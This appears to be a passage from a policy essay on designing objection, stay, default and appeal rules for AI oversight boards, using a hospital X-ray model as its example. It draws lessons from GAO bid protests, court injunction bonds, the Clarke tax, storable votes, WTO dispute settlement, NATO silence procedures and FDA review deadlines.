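The US government has decades of experience with objections that stop a decision automatically. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which also judges these disputes. If the company files in time, the agency generally can't award the contract, or let the winner start work, until GAO decides. A senior procurement official can override this stay by finding in writing that the matter is urgent or, if the agency has already awarded the contract, that going ahead is in the government's best interests. GAO (2025) described the system to Congress in a July letter about whether companies that lose protests should pay.

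By law, GAO must decide nearly every protest within 100 days. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2024, the 5,797 protests that went on to fuller development took 78 days on average, and the other 10,945 took 23. GAO again met every deadline in fiscal 2026, according to its November report, although a government shutdown had extended some by up to 43 days. So objectors can have a free-standing right to stop a decision without causing long delays, provided somebody has to rule on the objection.

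The stay matters because an objector who wins without one may gain little. In a dispute over military satellite terminals, the Air Force required bidders to offer equipment that was already certified, then chose a bidder whose modified terminal wasn't. The losing company, ATP Gov, missed the five-day window for an automatic stay, so the winner kept working. GAO upheld the protest and recommended that the Air Force evaluate the bids again or rewrite the requirements. The Air Force refused, citing cost, delay and national security, and offered to pay only ATP's protest costs. In its annual report for that fiscal year, GAO (2025) wrote that this left the company "with no effective relief". This was the only recommendation that an agency declined to carry out in full that year, so the case doesn't show that the risk is common.

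#### How many protests succeed

In fiscal 2025, GAO upheld 53 of the 380 protests it decided on their merits, or 14%. But 52% of protesters got some form of relief, mostly because agencies changed course before GAO ruled. If agencies tend to settle the strongest cases, the ones left for GAO will be weaker than average, and the 14% rate is a poor measure of how often protests in general have merit.

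The 52% also doesn't measure how many protests were sound. Agencies don't have to report why they give way, and some may do so because fixing a small complaint is quicker than defending a large contract. An AI review board that counted successful objections would have the same problem. A vendor might quietly retest its model after an objection, or pay for a pointless retest to end the delay, and in either case the board would have no ruling to count.

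#### Flat fees and private gains

Since May 2018, protesters have paid a filing fee, initially $350 and now $500, to fund GAO's electronic filing system. The fee is the same whatever the size of the contract, although protesters presumably gain more from winning or delaying a larger one. Companies protested about 1.6% of unclassified defence procurements from fiscal 2020 to 2024, and 7.4% of those worth more than $1 billion. This is consistent with larger gains attracting more protests at the same fee. But larger contracts may also be more complicated and give agencies more chances to make a mistake, so the figures don't establish that larger gains are the cause.

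Total filings fell by 31% between fiscal 2018 and 2024. GAO thinks the fee may have contributed, but its figures suggest that something else mattered too. Defence protests fell by 40%, from 1,316 to 796, while protests against all other agencies, which carried the same fee, fell by only about 22%. In 2018, the Defense Department started giving losing bidders fuller explanations, including written answers to their questions on some contracts. Congress had also raised the value at which companies can protest some defence orders, so the explanations can't account for the whole difference. Still, some companies probably protest to find out why they lost, and explaining the decision to them costs everyone less than charging them to protest.

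Officials worry most about incumbents, the companies that hold the existing contract. An incumbent that loses the competition for the next contract often keeps working and earning while a protest delays its replacement. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports a belief in the market, "whether true or not", that incumbents protest for this reason. In the formula, these earnings make *b* large, so a protest with no chance of success could still be profitable.

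#### The loser-pays pilot

Congress tried to deal with weak protests by making losers pay. According to Government Executive's *Defense Authorization Bill Allows Pilot Program on Curbing Bid Protests* (2017), the Senate wanted companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue to cover both the Defense Department's and GAO's costs of processing their failed protests. The final law set up a narrower pilot. According to SmallGovCon's *2018 NDAA*, companies had to cover only the Defense Department's costs, and only if their revenue was above $250 million and GAO had denied their protest. The pilot was to cover protests filed between October 2019 and September 2022.

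The pilot produced no evidence about whether loser-pays works. Congress repealed it in the defence act for fiscal 2021, and the Defense Department later told GAO that it had never collected payments. Venable (2024), a law firm, quotes Congress's explanation that the pilot would cover few protests and that cost data were lacking. Inside Government Contracts' *Should Bid Protest Losers Pay* (2023) describes a nearly identical proposal that the House passed two years after the repeal.

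In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress asked GAO to design another version, with standard charges for the government's costs and the winner's lost profits. GAO couldn't calculate them. The Defense Department doesn't track what protests cost it, and thought tracking this would cost more than it was worth. GAO reports that RAND (2018), in an earlier study for Congress, and Yukins, Drabkin and colleagues (2022), in *DOD Bid Protests*, had met the same obstacle. After several attempts at pricing, nobody has a reliable figure for D.

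A plausible guess could also be far too high. GAO points out that a delayed contractor often earns its profit later, since the agency can usually shift the contract dates. The contractor loses the use of the money for a few months and may have to pay idle staff, but those losses are much smaller than the whole profit. An AI vendor would likewise overstate the cost of a month's delay if it counted every sale in that month as lost.

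GAO declined to endorse loser-pays. It expected companies to protest less, bid less often and raise their prices to cover the risk. Small businesses file more than 60% of protests and would find the costs hardest to bear, but exempting them would lead to disputes about which companies count as small. GAO also objected to receiving the money, because people might suspect it of dismissing protests to get paid. An AI oversight body has the same reason not to keep the bonds it declares forfeit. A week later, Patton's testimony to a House committee, *Bid Protest Reform* (2025), described GAO as neutral on the idea.

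#### A small bond for incumbents

GAO offered two options in case Congress wanted to go ahead anyway. One would let the Defense Department reclaim the profit an incumbent earned during a protest with no reasonable basis. This closely matches the formula, because the forfeit equals *b*. Congress chose something milder in section 875 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA* (Harrison, 2026) explains that officials may withhold up to 5% of what they pay an incumbent on a temporary contract or extension during its protest. The incumbent loses that money only if GAO dismisses the protest for having no reasonable basis in law or fact, and the dismissal becomes final.

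This works like a bond that the government holds back from the objector's own earnings, so nobody has to raise cash. But 5% may be too little to remove the gain. GAO cites estimates that government contractors' profit margins run from about 7% to 13%. If an incumbent earns 10% on a temporary contract worth $1 million a month, a baseless protest that lasts 23 days brings it about $780,000 in revenue and $78,000 in profit, and it forfeits at most $39,000. Legal fees could easily use up the rest. On a contract twenty times as large, it would keep about $780,000 before legal fees, so the protest might well still be profitable.

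Bartolanzo and Dolman argue in *The 5 Percent Squeeze* that the provision could deter legitimate protests disproportionately. An honest incumbent may not know whether GAO will find its case reasonable, and having 5% of its income withheld could hurt even if it gets the money back. The narrow trigger limits this danger because a company that loses a reasonable case forfeits nothing. Under the abandoned pilot, a large company would have paid whenever GAO denied its protest.

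GAO itself preferred to ask for better evidence at the start. It proposes to replace its requirement of "allegations or evidence" with one of credible allegations with supporting evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *GAO's Enhanced Legal Standard for Government Contract Bid Protests* notes that this applies to all protests, not only defence ones. This is difficult for protesters because they get the agency's records only after meeting the standard. Prince, Pachter and colleagues (2025), in *GAO Section 885 Response*, warn that the proposed changes may undercut the protest process. GAO thinks too strict a standard would discourage protests and bidding, and presents this one mainly as a clarification of what it already asks for.

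The formula leaves out how people behave when they might face an objection. In procurement, officials who fear a protest may prepare more carefully, so the right to object can improve decisions even when nobody uses it. They may also choose by lowest price because that is easier to defend, even when a better product would be worth the extra money. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests* (2015) describes both reactions. Similarly, a hospital vendor facing a demanding board might run better tests, or offer a simpler tool that would attract fewer questions. The better testing is a reason to charge less for objections than the formula suggests, but the shift toward whatever is easiest to defend is a reason not to charge too little.

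### Bonds for court injunctions

US federal courts price a similar kind of delay case by case. Someone who seeks a preliminary injunction, which stops an action while the case continues, must normally provide security under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If the injunction proves wrongful, the security pays for the losses it caused. The judge decides what amount is proper, based partly on how likely the applicant is to win.

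Judges often set very low bonds for public-interest groups. In *Friends of the Earth v. Brinegar* (1975), a dispute over the expansion of San Francisco's airport, an appeals court reduced an environmental group's bond from $4.5 million to $1,000, reasoning that a large bond would stop such groups from enforcing environmental law. This left the airport with almost no protection against a wrongful delay, because the bond generally caps what the injured party can recover.

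Setting bonds case by case comes closer to the formula than a uniform fee does, since a judge can ask a commercial rival for millions and a charity for a token sum, but it also makes the price less predictable. The amount can become politically contested too. In March 2025 the White House told government lawyers to seek bonds in suits against federal policies. An AI oversight body that set its bonds this way would need published criteria, and someone other than the proposal's sponsor to apply them.

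### The Clarke pivot tax

The designer's job would be easier if members had a reason to state honestly how much a decision matters to them. The economist Edward Clarke found a way to give them one in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971). Everyone reports what the proposal is worth to them in money, with losses as negative numbers, and it goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the net loss the change causes everyone else.

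Suppose three hospital departments are deciding whether to start using the X-ray model now or wait a year. Radiology would gain $50,000 from starting now and the emergency department would gain $30,000. Geriatrics expects to lose $60,000 through extra follow-up work. The total is $20,000 in favour, so the hospital starts now. Without radiology, the total would have been $30,000 against, so radiology pays $30,000. Without the emergency department, it would have been $10,000 against, so that department pays $10,000. Geriatrics didn't change the outcome and pays nothing.

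Geriatrics could have stopped the model by claiming a loss of $100,000. It would then have owed $80,000, the amount the other two departments would lose, to avoid a real loss of $60,000, leaving it $20,000 worse off. If its true loss were $100,000, it would be worth paying $80,000 to prevent it, and understating the loss could only risk losing the vote. No department can do better than report its true loss, whatever the others report.

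The tax is a special case of the price formula. Geriatrics bears all of the harm, gains nothing else from delay and spends nothing on its case, so *s* = 1, *b* = 0, *k* = 0 and *p* = D. But Clarke's rule also charges supporters when they change the decision. Most objection rules charge only the people who want to stop a proposal, so pushing a risky one through is free.

Groups can defeat the tax by cooperating. Suppose two departments would each lose $30,000 and the supporters would gain $80,000, so the model should go ahead. If both opponents claim to lose $100,000, the model stops. It would still have stopped if either one had reported nothing, so neither changed the outcome alone and neither pays. If the hospital returns the revenue to the departments in proportion to what each paid, the tax no longer deters anyone, so the money generally has to go somewhere else. The honesty result also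 covers only the departments' own losses, but patients bear most of the harm from a missed tumour and don't submit a report.

Even a tax that worked perfectly would let whoever can pay decide whether patients face a risk, which would make some people uneasy. A hospital department with a large budget will report larger sums than a poor one that cares just as much. Charging money may also change how people think about their duty. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that started fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Similarly, a board member who has paid a fee might feel entitled to obstruct, while one with doubts might decide that speaking up isn't worth the money. This is a guess from a very different setting, but it is a reason for caution.

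Some of the unease goes away if the price only buys a hearing and the board then judges the objection on its merits. It remains if the price buys a veto, because an objector may then be able to halt a proposal just by paying. It also remains if objectors can sell their withdrawal, since a vendor could pay a charity to drop its objection while patients still face the risk. A board can ban such payments. It can also waive the price for any objection that identifies a specific danger to life or a breach of law, though someone will then need to check that objectors aren't claiming these grounds for every objection.

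### Allowances and storable votes

Giving each member an allowance of objections avoids charging money. If each member of the hospital board may object three times a year, using one objection means giving up a later one, which is no harder for the patient representative than for the vendor's delegate.

However, the price of using an objection from an allowance is the chance to use it later, and that price changes over the year for reasons unrelated to D. Suppose the harm in each review is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a member has one objection left and wants to prevent as much harm as she can. With ten reviews still to come, she should save it unless the present harm is above 86. With one to come, she should use it on anything above 50. At the last review of the year she gives up nothing by objecting, so she might as well object to a trivial fault. A board that followed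 this rule would be too lenient early in the year and too strict near the end.

Someone who wants to get a dangerous model approved could also submit several doubtful ones first, so that critics use up their objections. The board can reduce both problems by returning objections it upholds and by replacing used ones at intervals instead of all at once in January. It also needs an exception for grave hazards, because the limit could otherwise prevent the only security specialist from reporting a fourth serious flaw.

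The economist Alessandra Casella developed a gentler version in *Storable Votes* (2005). Members vote on a series of proposals and can save votes from one for use on another, and whichever side casts more votes wins. Suppose five board members have two votes each to cast across two models. Three of them would gain 1 each from model A and 3 each from model B. The other two would lose 4 each from A and 1 each from B. Under majority rule both models pass, for a total gain of 2. With storable votes, the minority can put all four of its votes on A. The majority cares more about B, so its members cast at most one vote each on A and lose, 4 to 3 at best. The board rejects A and passes B, for a total gain of 7.

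Voters seem able to use the system without calculating the best strategy. Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey tested it in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (2006). Subjects didn't find the exact best strategies, which are hard to calculate, but they cast more votes when more was at stake, and their total gains came very close to what the theory predicts for perfect play. In *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2008), Casella, Palfrey and Raymond Riezman found that minorities in the laboratory won about as often as predicted, with little or no loss to the group as a whole.

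Casella and colleagues also used the 2006 student elections at Columbia University to estimate the effect of a single bonus vote. They asked students where they would cast one and simulated the results. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there was an 85% to 95% chance that total welfare rose. The students never cast the extra votes, and nobody's safety was at stake, so the study supports the general idea more than any particular rule for AI reviews.

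Storable votes still let a determined majority win whatever it cares about most. Cohen and Suzor similarly object that quadratic voting doesn't restrain a majority that is strongly opposed to equity. If three members of a hospital board badly want a model that endangers a small group of patients, the other two can't stop it, however many votes they save. A protection that must hold every time should therefore be a rule or a veto.

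Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) gives a more general account of why allowances work. It covers many independent decisions of the same kind, where the designer knows how often each level of concern should arise. Each member must report the levels in those proportions. If one review in five usually raises a serious concern, a member with 100 reviews has to mark exactly 20 as serious. Marking a trivial case as serious leaves her with fewer marks for the cases that matter to her, so she does best by being as truthful as the quota allows.

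The quota forces some errors, because the real number of serious cases will rarely be exactly 20. With a quota of two in ten reviews, an otherwise honest member misreports about 10% of the reviews on average. With 100 reviews, the error rate falls to about 3%, and it approaches zero as the number of reviews grows. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the loss from members' private motives also becomes negligible as reviews increase, and their method requires no payments.

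A hospital that reviews hundreds of small scheduling and transcription tools might come close enough to these conditions to try a quota. A company that releases a few powerful models a year does not, because it makes too few decisions for the errors to average out, the stakes differ enormously between releases, and nobody knows how many of the next ten models will be dangerous. A quota based on the last ten could leave a safety board with no objections left when it reviews a dangerous model.

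## Setting deadlines, defaults and appeals

The price of an objection affects how often members object, but the length of each delay depends mostly on deadlines and on what happens when nobody rules in time. Suppose the hospital's board has thirty days to decide on the X-ray model. If the rules set only that deadline, nobody knows whether radiologists may start using the model on day 31.

### Who has to act before time runs out

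If silence means approval, anyone with doubts, such as the patient representative, has thirty days to find evidence, persuade a colleague and get a vote. If silence means refusal, the vendor has to get the board to meet and vote. Whichever side the default favours can gain by stalling. Rules that give a government thirty days to examine a frontier model before release leave the same problem unresolved unless they specify what happens if the government hasn't decided by the deadline.

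A deadline can also force a decision without favouring either answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people affected by a US agency's delay can sue to compel an action the law requires, and that Congress can set penalties for lateness. When a court orders an agency to decide, it generally leaves the answer to the agency. A hospital could do something similar more cheaply by passing any overdue decision to a named deputy, who must rule within a week.

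### When silence should mean approval

A simple test is to let silence mean approval only if the expected harm of an unreviewed release is below the cost of waiting for the review. If *q* is the chance of a serious fault, L the loss it would cause, *w* the weekly cost of delay and T the number of weeks the review still needs, silence should mean approval when

*q*L < *w*T

A hospital might ask its oversight board to approve software that sorts appointment letters. The hospital thinks there is a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $20,000 to fix, so the expected harm is $400. Sorting letters by hand costs $1,000 a week and the board needs two more weeks, so waiting would cost $2,000. Because that is more than the expected harm, the software should count as approved if the board doesn't respond by the deadline.

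Suppose a version of the X-ray model reads scans without a radiologist checking them, and has a 5% chance of a fault that would do $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000. If delay costs $20,000 a week and the review needs four more weeks, waiting costs $80,000. Silence should therefore mean refusal, even if the chance of a fault were only 1%, because the expected harm would still be $100,000.

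The test slightly favours waiting because it assumes that the review would catch every fault. If the board catches 60% of faults, waiting prevents $300,000 of expected harm instead of $500,000. That doesn't change the answer here, but a long wait isn't justified if the review would catch almost nothing.

However, *q* should be the chance of a fault among proposals that reach the deadline without a decision. That chance is probably higher than the average for all proposals, because boards tend to settle easy cases early. A vendor that knows silence means approval may also submit its weakest product when many board members are on holiday.

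The loss depends on how easily someone can undo the release. The hospital can switch off the X-ray model within minutes of discovering a fault, so L covers only the harm done before the shutdown. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't recall the copies.

Only the cost of the remaining wait matters when deciding whether to skip a review. If the hospital has already waited thirty weeks, it has lost $600,000, but that loss is no reason to skip a review that needs four more weeks. If the review had no end in sight, the cost of waiting would exceed the expected harm after another 25 weeks. A default of refusal therefore needs someone who can force a decision, or the board will eventually face strong pressure to release the model unreviewed. The hospital could also choose a default between release and refusal, such as letting the model run while a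 radiologist still reads every scan.

### Two defaults at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses opposite defaults within one dispute system. A government that thinks another has broken trade rules can ask for an expert panel to rule on the complaint, and the losing side can appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body. All member governments sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which sets up the panels, adopts their reports and appoints the appeal judges.

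The ordinary WTO rule for these decisions is consensus, which means that any member present can block a proposal by formally objecting. Panels, reports and retaliation follow the opposite rule, known as negative or reverse consensus. As Japan's trade ministry, METI, explains, the request succeeds unless every member present objects. Blocking a report would require even the winner of the case to object, so adoption is close to automatic. Under the earlier trade system, the loser could block the report alone.

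According to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, a member that objects to a report must give written reasons at least ten days before the Dispute Settlement Body meets to consider it. But the objection is only advisory, and the body adopts the report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it.

A meeting on 24 November 2026 produced an example of each default. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties and the United States refused. That refusal can delay the panel only until Brazil asks again at a later meeting, because one member can't block the same request twice. Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, then proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States objected and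 blocked the proposal again, because appointments need ordinary consensus.

The United States has blocked the appointment of WTO appeals judges since 2017, St. James notes in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. Judges' terms expired one by one until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear an appeal. The Biden administration kept the block in place, according to Howse in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. The EU maintains in the EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) that since 11 December 2019 the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal.

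The blocked appointments also weakened the rule on reports. The Dispute Settlement Body can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court without judges stays pending indefinitely. A losing government can therefore stop a ruling by appealing, regaining much of the veto that reverse consensus took away. In February 2026 the United States itself appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

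The United States objects that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) repeats that nobody has addressed its fundamental concerns. Reverse consensus may have contributed to the deadlock. A government that can hardly ever stop a ruling it considers wrong has more reason to fight over who makes the rulings, and governments could still veto appointments.

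Governments have found ways around the deadlock. Some have joined an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitration. China and Türkiye, in a dispute over electric vehicles, have repeatedly asked for more time before the Dispute Settlement Body considers a panel report from July. Their latest extension runs to 17 December. These arrangements only work if both sides cooperate, so they help least when a losing government is determined to avoid the ruling.

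Reports and appointments are different decisions, so comparing them isn't a controlled test. But the same member objected to both proposals on the same day, and one objection caused a short delay while the other extended a nine-year blockage. An AI oversight body with an appeal panel should let panel members stay in office until they are replaced. Otherwise a member who dislikes the panel's decisions can disable it by blocking appointments.

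### The silence procedure

Diplomats sometimes make approval the default without giving up their vetoes. Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text passes unless a member objects in time.

The United Nations adopted this method when the COVID-19 pandemic made meeting impractical. The UN General Assembly's *Decision 74/544* (2020) let the Assembly's president circulate draft decisions for at least 72 hours. According to a statement to the Assembly in IPS's *The First “Virtual” Post-Pandemic UN General Assembly Meeting* (2020), members had adopted more than 70 decisions and resolutions this way by early September. The official list in the UN General Assembly's *Decision 74/571* (2020) includes routine business such as audited accounts.

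The military alliance NATO uses the procedure for far more sensitive decisions. According to Michel's *NATO Decisionmaking*, a government "breaks silence" by objecting in writing before the deadline, and the text then normally goes back for more negotiation. No official can overrule the objection. In late 2001, for example, one government stopped NATO's planners from preparing options to support humanitarian relief in Afghanistan.

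A government can also stay silent about something it would not vote for. Greece let NATO authorise the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 although polls showed that about 95% of Greeks opposed the intervention. Michel thinks domestic pressure would probably have made Greece vote against the bombing in a show of hands, and that one or two other reluctant governments might have followed. *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that governments didn't have to vote for the war, only to object explicitly if they opposed it.

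The procedure therefore makes it slightly harder to object, because the objector has to act alone and in writing, and easier to go along. That suits an alliance that needs a common position, but it is riskier for a safety board, where the uneasy member who doesn't want to stand out may be the one who has noticed the problem.

A busy reviewer may stay silent because she hasn't opened the file, whereas Greece's government knew what it was accepting. If each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of reading a routine proposal before the deadline, and they decide independently, about a third of proposals will go unread (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Each reviewer may also assume that somebody else has read the file. A board that treats silence as consent for low-risk software could require two members to confirm that they have read the file before the objection period begins.

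### What happened when US drug reviews got deadlines

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies in exchange for faster reviews. The agency had to finish nine in ten reviews on time, which meant six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. A drug isn't automatically approved if the FDA misses the deadline, but the late review counts against the agency's target, which could affect tens of millions of dollars in fees.

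The average FDA review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

The FDA found mistakes in the data Carpenter and colleagues used to link drug approvals made just before deadlines to later safety problems. Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures, in Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved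 near a deadline, 15% later left the market or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, compared with 5% of the other 226. That is about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could change the comparison considerably.

In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its month-six level. Before the deadlines existed, the rate did not peak in month six.

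Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for the others, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The researchers suspect that the deadlines cut short the final discussions, when reviewers work out labels and plans for managing risk. Because their data include only approved drugs, they can't show whether deadlines also led to false stops. Deadlines may have done so, since rejecting a drug before the deadline often just returns the work to the company.

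Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study still contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a paper by a different team in the medical journal *JAMA*, again found a link. Among 222 treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so quick reviews are not necessarily careless. The FDA may approve straightforward drugs early and harder ones near the deadline, which could explain part of the difference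 even if reviewers never rush.

Rushing can also happen without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that almost 19% of approvals in their international data came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before big national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in East Asia. Drugs approved at these times had more reported adverse effects. Drugs approved in December didn't appear more complex, and companies didn't seem to time their applications for a December decision.

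Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They call this a rough calculation, and it leaves out patients who benefit from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, some rushing could do more good than harm, though it would be odd to relax standards only in December.

It is well established that drug approvals bunch up before deadlines. This plausibly affects safety, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An AI board with deadlines should expect similar bunching. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which the regulator reviews some drugs from busy periods again before giving final permission. Similarly, when a decision comes in the last few days before a deadline, a hospital could approve a model for one ward, then check it again before extending it to the rest.

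### A suspensive objection, step by step

A suspensive objection can give one worried member time without letting her hold up a release indefinitely. The procedure below would suit the hospital's board, although the number of days is only an example.

1. A member objects before the release date, and a 14-day stay starts automatically. Nobody has to approve it, because a member who needed the chair's permission would have little protection from the chair.
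2. Within two days, the member gives a written reason. It identifies the harm she fears, her grounds for fearing it and the result that would satisfy her. For the X-ray model, this might be an error rate below some level on 200 scans of patients over eighty.
3. The model's sponsor responds, and a second body decides by day 14 whether to renew the stay. This could be a panel of three people from other departments who neither bought the model nor objected to it. Renewal needs a majority and a statement of what work remains.
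4. If the panel doesn't renew the stay, the objection lapses. The member can't restart it without new evidence.

The lapse ends the stay, but the default determines whether the model then goes into use. If the board has already approved the letter-sorting software, or silence counts as approval, the hospital can start using it. The unsupervised X-ray model would still need the board's explicit approval. Without this distinction, a panel that failed to meet could release a model that should wait under the default test.

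A board can work out the maximum delay in advance. If it holds 40 reviews a year and 30% draw objections, the 12 objections, at up to 14 days each, add at most 168 days of delay, or an average of 4.2 days per review. The hospital could lose all 168 days, almost half a year, if it handled one release at a time, but reviews usually overlap, so the calendar delay is usually shorter.

This maximum assumes one stay per release and no renewals. Other rules allow much longer delays:

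| Rule | Longest delay for one release | Total for 12 releases | Average over 40 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stay, no renewal | 14 days | 168 days | 4.2 days |
| One stay and one renewal | 28 days | 336 days | 8.4 days |
| Five members object in turn, no renewals | 70 days | 840 days | 21 days |

Five members who object one after another delay a release longer than a renewed stay does, and they don't need a second body's agreement. The rules should therefore make all objections to a release run at the same time and require members to raise them during the first stay.

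If each week of delay cost $20,000, the 168 days would cost $480,000. That is slightly less than the expected harm from releasing the unsupervised X-ray model without a review, so preventing one such release a year would offset the cost of all 12 stays. For letter-sorting software, a 14-day stay would cost about five times the expected harm, so an advisory objection would probably be enough.

The second body may also rush on day 13, as drug reviewers seem to do before their deadlines. Giving it the papers on day 2 helps, and so does letting it renew for a few days when a specific test is nearly finished.

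### Who hears an appeal, and how often

Either side may think the panel got it wrong and appeal. The person who hears the appeal should not have sponsored the model, objected to it or sat on the panel, and should not depend on the release for a bonus or a budget. In a hospital this could be the medical director, unless she chose the model. A small company may have nobody suitable and need to keep an outside expert on call.

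If only one side can appeal, extra levels of appeal favour that side. Suppose a vendor with a faulty model has a 20% chance of winning at each level and can keep appealing until it wins. If the decisions are independent, its chance of winning rises to about 49% over three levels (1 − 0.8³). If both sides can appeal, only the last decision counts, and the earlier levels mostly add time. One appeal is enough for most releases.

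The grounds for appeal can be narrower than those at the first hearing. An appellant could have to show that the panel ignored evidence, broke its own procedure or had a conflict of interest. This prevents a second argument about the same 200 scans. But it also lets a wrong decision stand if the panel followed every rule and still misjudged the danger, so a hospital might allow a full rehearing for models that could cause deaths.

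The rules must also cover what happens while an appeal is pending. The WTO's experience shows the danger of letting an appeal suspend a ruling when nobody can hear the appeal. A simple protection is to let the panel's decision stand if no one decides the appeal within 14 days. Neither a vendor nor an objector then gains anything by appealing to an absent director.

### Emergency stops

Some dangers appear only after release. If the X-ray model misses two obvious tumours in one morning, the radiologist on duty shouldn't have to wait for a board meeting to stop using it. The rules can let her switch it off at once for up to three days while the second body decides what to do.

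The default test works here too, with the cost of stopping in place of the cost of waiting. Suppose stopping the model for three days costs $10,000 in overtime. If there is a 5% chance that the model has a fault that would do $1 million of harm in that time, stopping it prevents $50,000 of expected harm. The radiologist should stop it even though she is probably mistaken about the fault, and nobody should punish her if she is.

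Stopping a system can also be dangerous. If the hospital has moved its radiologists to other work because the model reads the scans, switching it off could leave patients waiting for a diagnosis. Before approving a system, a board should therefore ask how the hospital would manage without it for three days. The answer also helps determine what happens if the second body doesn't rule in time. The X-ray model should probably stay off, while software that directs ambulances might have to come back on under close supervision.

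### Reopening an approval when a system changes

An approval can become outdated without anyone making a new decision. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, points out that a provider may update a model, or a company may connect it to other tools, while the paperwork still refers to the original version. Staff may also start using a tool approved for summarising documents to rank them, or defer to a system that was meant only to advise them. Erpenbach recommends treating significant updates, changes of provider and new integrations as events that may reopen an approval.

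The difficult part is deciding which changes are significant. If the hospital has 40 approved systems and each supplier sends an update every month, the board would receive 480 updates a year, twelve times its current number of reviews. The board can't examine them all as new proposals, and if it tried, its members would probably stop reading them.

It would help to record what each approval covers, including the version, the task, the patients and who checks the output. An update that leaves the task, patients and checker unchanged could be approved if it passes a fixed set of test scans and nobody objects. A change to any of these, such as using the X-ray model on children instead of adults or removing the radiologist's check, would need a new approval before it takes effect. The hospital's contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version running until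 the new one is approved. Otherwise the board may learn of a change only after it has happened.

Some changes are too gradual to set off any of these triggers. Radiologists may spend a little less time on each scan as they come to trust the model, and after a year their check may be worth very little. An expiry date makes the sponsor show, perhaps every twelve months, that the model still does what the board approved. This puts the burden of proof on the sponsor, who wants to keep using the system and has the records. The hospital should spread the expiry dates over the year so that the board doesn't have to review all the renewals at once.

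## Handling objections in AI standards committees

The hospital's board decides about one model at a time, but thousands of products may have to meet a standards committee's requirements. Deadlock can also do a different kind of harm. Patients may miss a useful tool if the hospital board deadlocks over a model, but when a committee deadlocks over a safety standard, products usually stay on sale without having to meet it, so a false stop in the committee can lead to false passes in the market.

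### Consensus at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies, each of which has one vote. By July 2026, their joint AI committee had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition adds that consensus need not mean unanimity. These conditions limit who can block a text. A member who objects once and then drops the objection hasn't sustained it, a quibble about wording isn't substantial, and one company may not be an important part of the concerned interests.

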